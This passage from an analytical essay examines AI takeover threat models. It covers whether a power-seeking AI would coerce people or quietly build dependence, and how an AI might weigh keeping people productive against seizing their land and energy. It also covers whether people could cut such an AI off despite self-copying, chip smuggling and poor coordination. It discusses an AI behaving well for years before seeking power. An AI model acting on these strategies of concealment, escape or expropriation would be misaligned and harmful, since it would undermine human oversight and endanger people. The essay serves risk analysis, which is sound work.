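A threat would also reveal that the AI was hostile. Carlsmith thinks a frightening failure could lead to globally coordinated bans that now seem out of the question. He doubts that warnings will always be enough, and compares the risk to climate change, which governments have known about for decades without solving. But a sudden blackout with demands attached would be much harder to ignore than a gradual rise in temperature. An AI that could foresee this reaction would have good reason to avoid open threats, so it seems more likely to gain power by people quietly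 coming to depend on it than by issuing an ultimatum.

### If the AI can simply take what it needs

The poor record of coercion is reassuring only if the AI needs people to comply. An AI with enough robots to run mines, factories and power stations could divert electricity from homes to its own computers without anyone's cooperation.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how easily an AI could do without human help. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic analyses rely heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily, by many different routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try would face more complex trade-offs. Its position would be more like that of a state considering an embargo, and the evidence on sanctions would be more relevant.

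The economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that even a superintelligence that wanted only to enrich itself might not take everything. If people could flee to a rival AI, competition would limit how badly each AI could treat them. If a single AI had trapped everyone, it would still benefit from what people produced, so it would have a reason to keep them productive.

A simple example shows how this second argument works and where it could fail. Suppose people would produce 100 if they kept everything, and their output falls in proportion to the share the AI takes. The AI does best by taking half, which leaves people producing 50 and gives it 25. If the land and energy they use would be worth only 10 to the AI in other uses, it gains more by leaving the people in place. But if machines do most of the work and people could produce only 20, the AI could take at most 5 from them, so it would gain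 more by taking the land and energy.

Gradual disempowerment thus undermines Thompson's reassurance. As human labor becomes less valuable, an AI loses less by harming the people who supply it. Competition between AI systems might still help, but only if at least one rival would treat people better and could protect them.

### Could people cut off the AI instead?

People could also try to deny an AI electricity, chips or access to data centers. This would not require the AI to agree to anything, so the poor record of coercion is not evidence against this approach. But it could still fail if the AI found substitutes or if supplies leaked through.

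An AI that lost one data center could move to another if someone were willing to host it. Carlsmith warns that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to remove, and that people might have to shut down the internet or destroy existing computers to remove it. Chip controls show that limits on computing power can be evaded, since smugglers still supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

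Denial also requires governments to cooperate. If five governments each independently had a 90 percent chance of joining a shutdown, the chance that all five would join would be 59 percent. With 20 governments, it would be 12 percent. Most AI computing power is in the United States and China, which helps, but a system that needed only 1 percent of the world's supply could survive on computers in other countries.

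MIRI doubts that people could agree on a shutdown in time. It recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting power for two minutes in his honor but dropped the idea because of the likely cost and danger. MIRI also writes that nothing like an off switch exists for advanced AI.

The Fable case partly contradicts this. One government order took two leading models offline worldwide almost immediately, although many customers relied on them. But the company cooperated, the models did not resist, and customers could switch to others. Even so, objections came within days and the models were back within three weeks. Shutting down every comparable system for months would be far harder.

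The chance of success would also depend on when people tried to cut the AI off. Carlsmith notes that an AI with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release because open power-seeking was not yet worth the risk. By the time it gave people a clear reason to cut it off, they might depend on it too heavily to do so. If people regularly practiced running essential services without it, a shutdown would do less damage, much as an oil reserve reduces the damage from an embargo.
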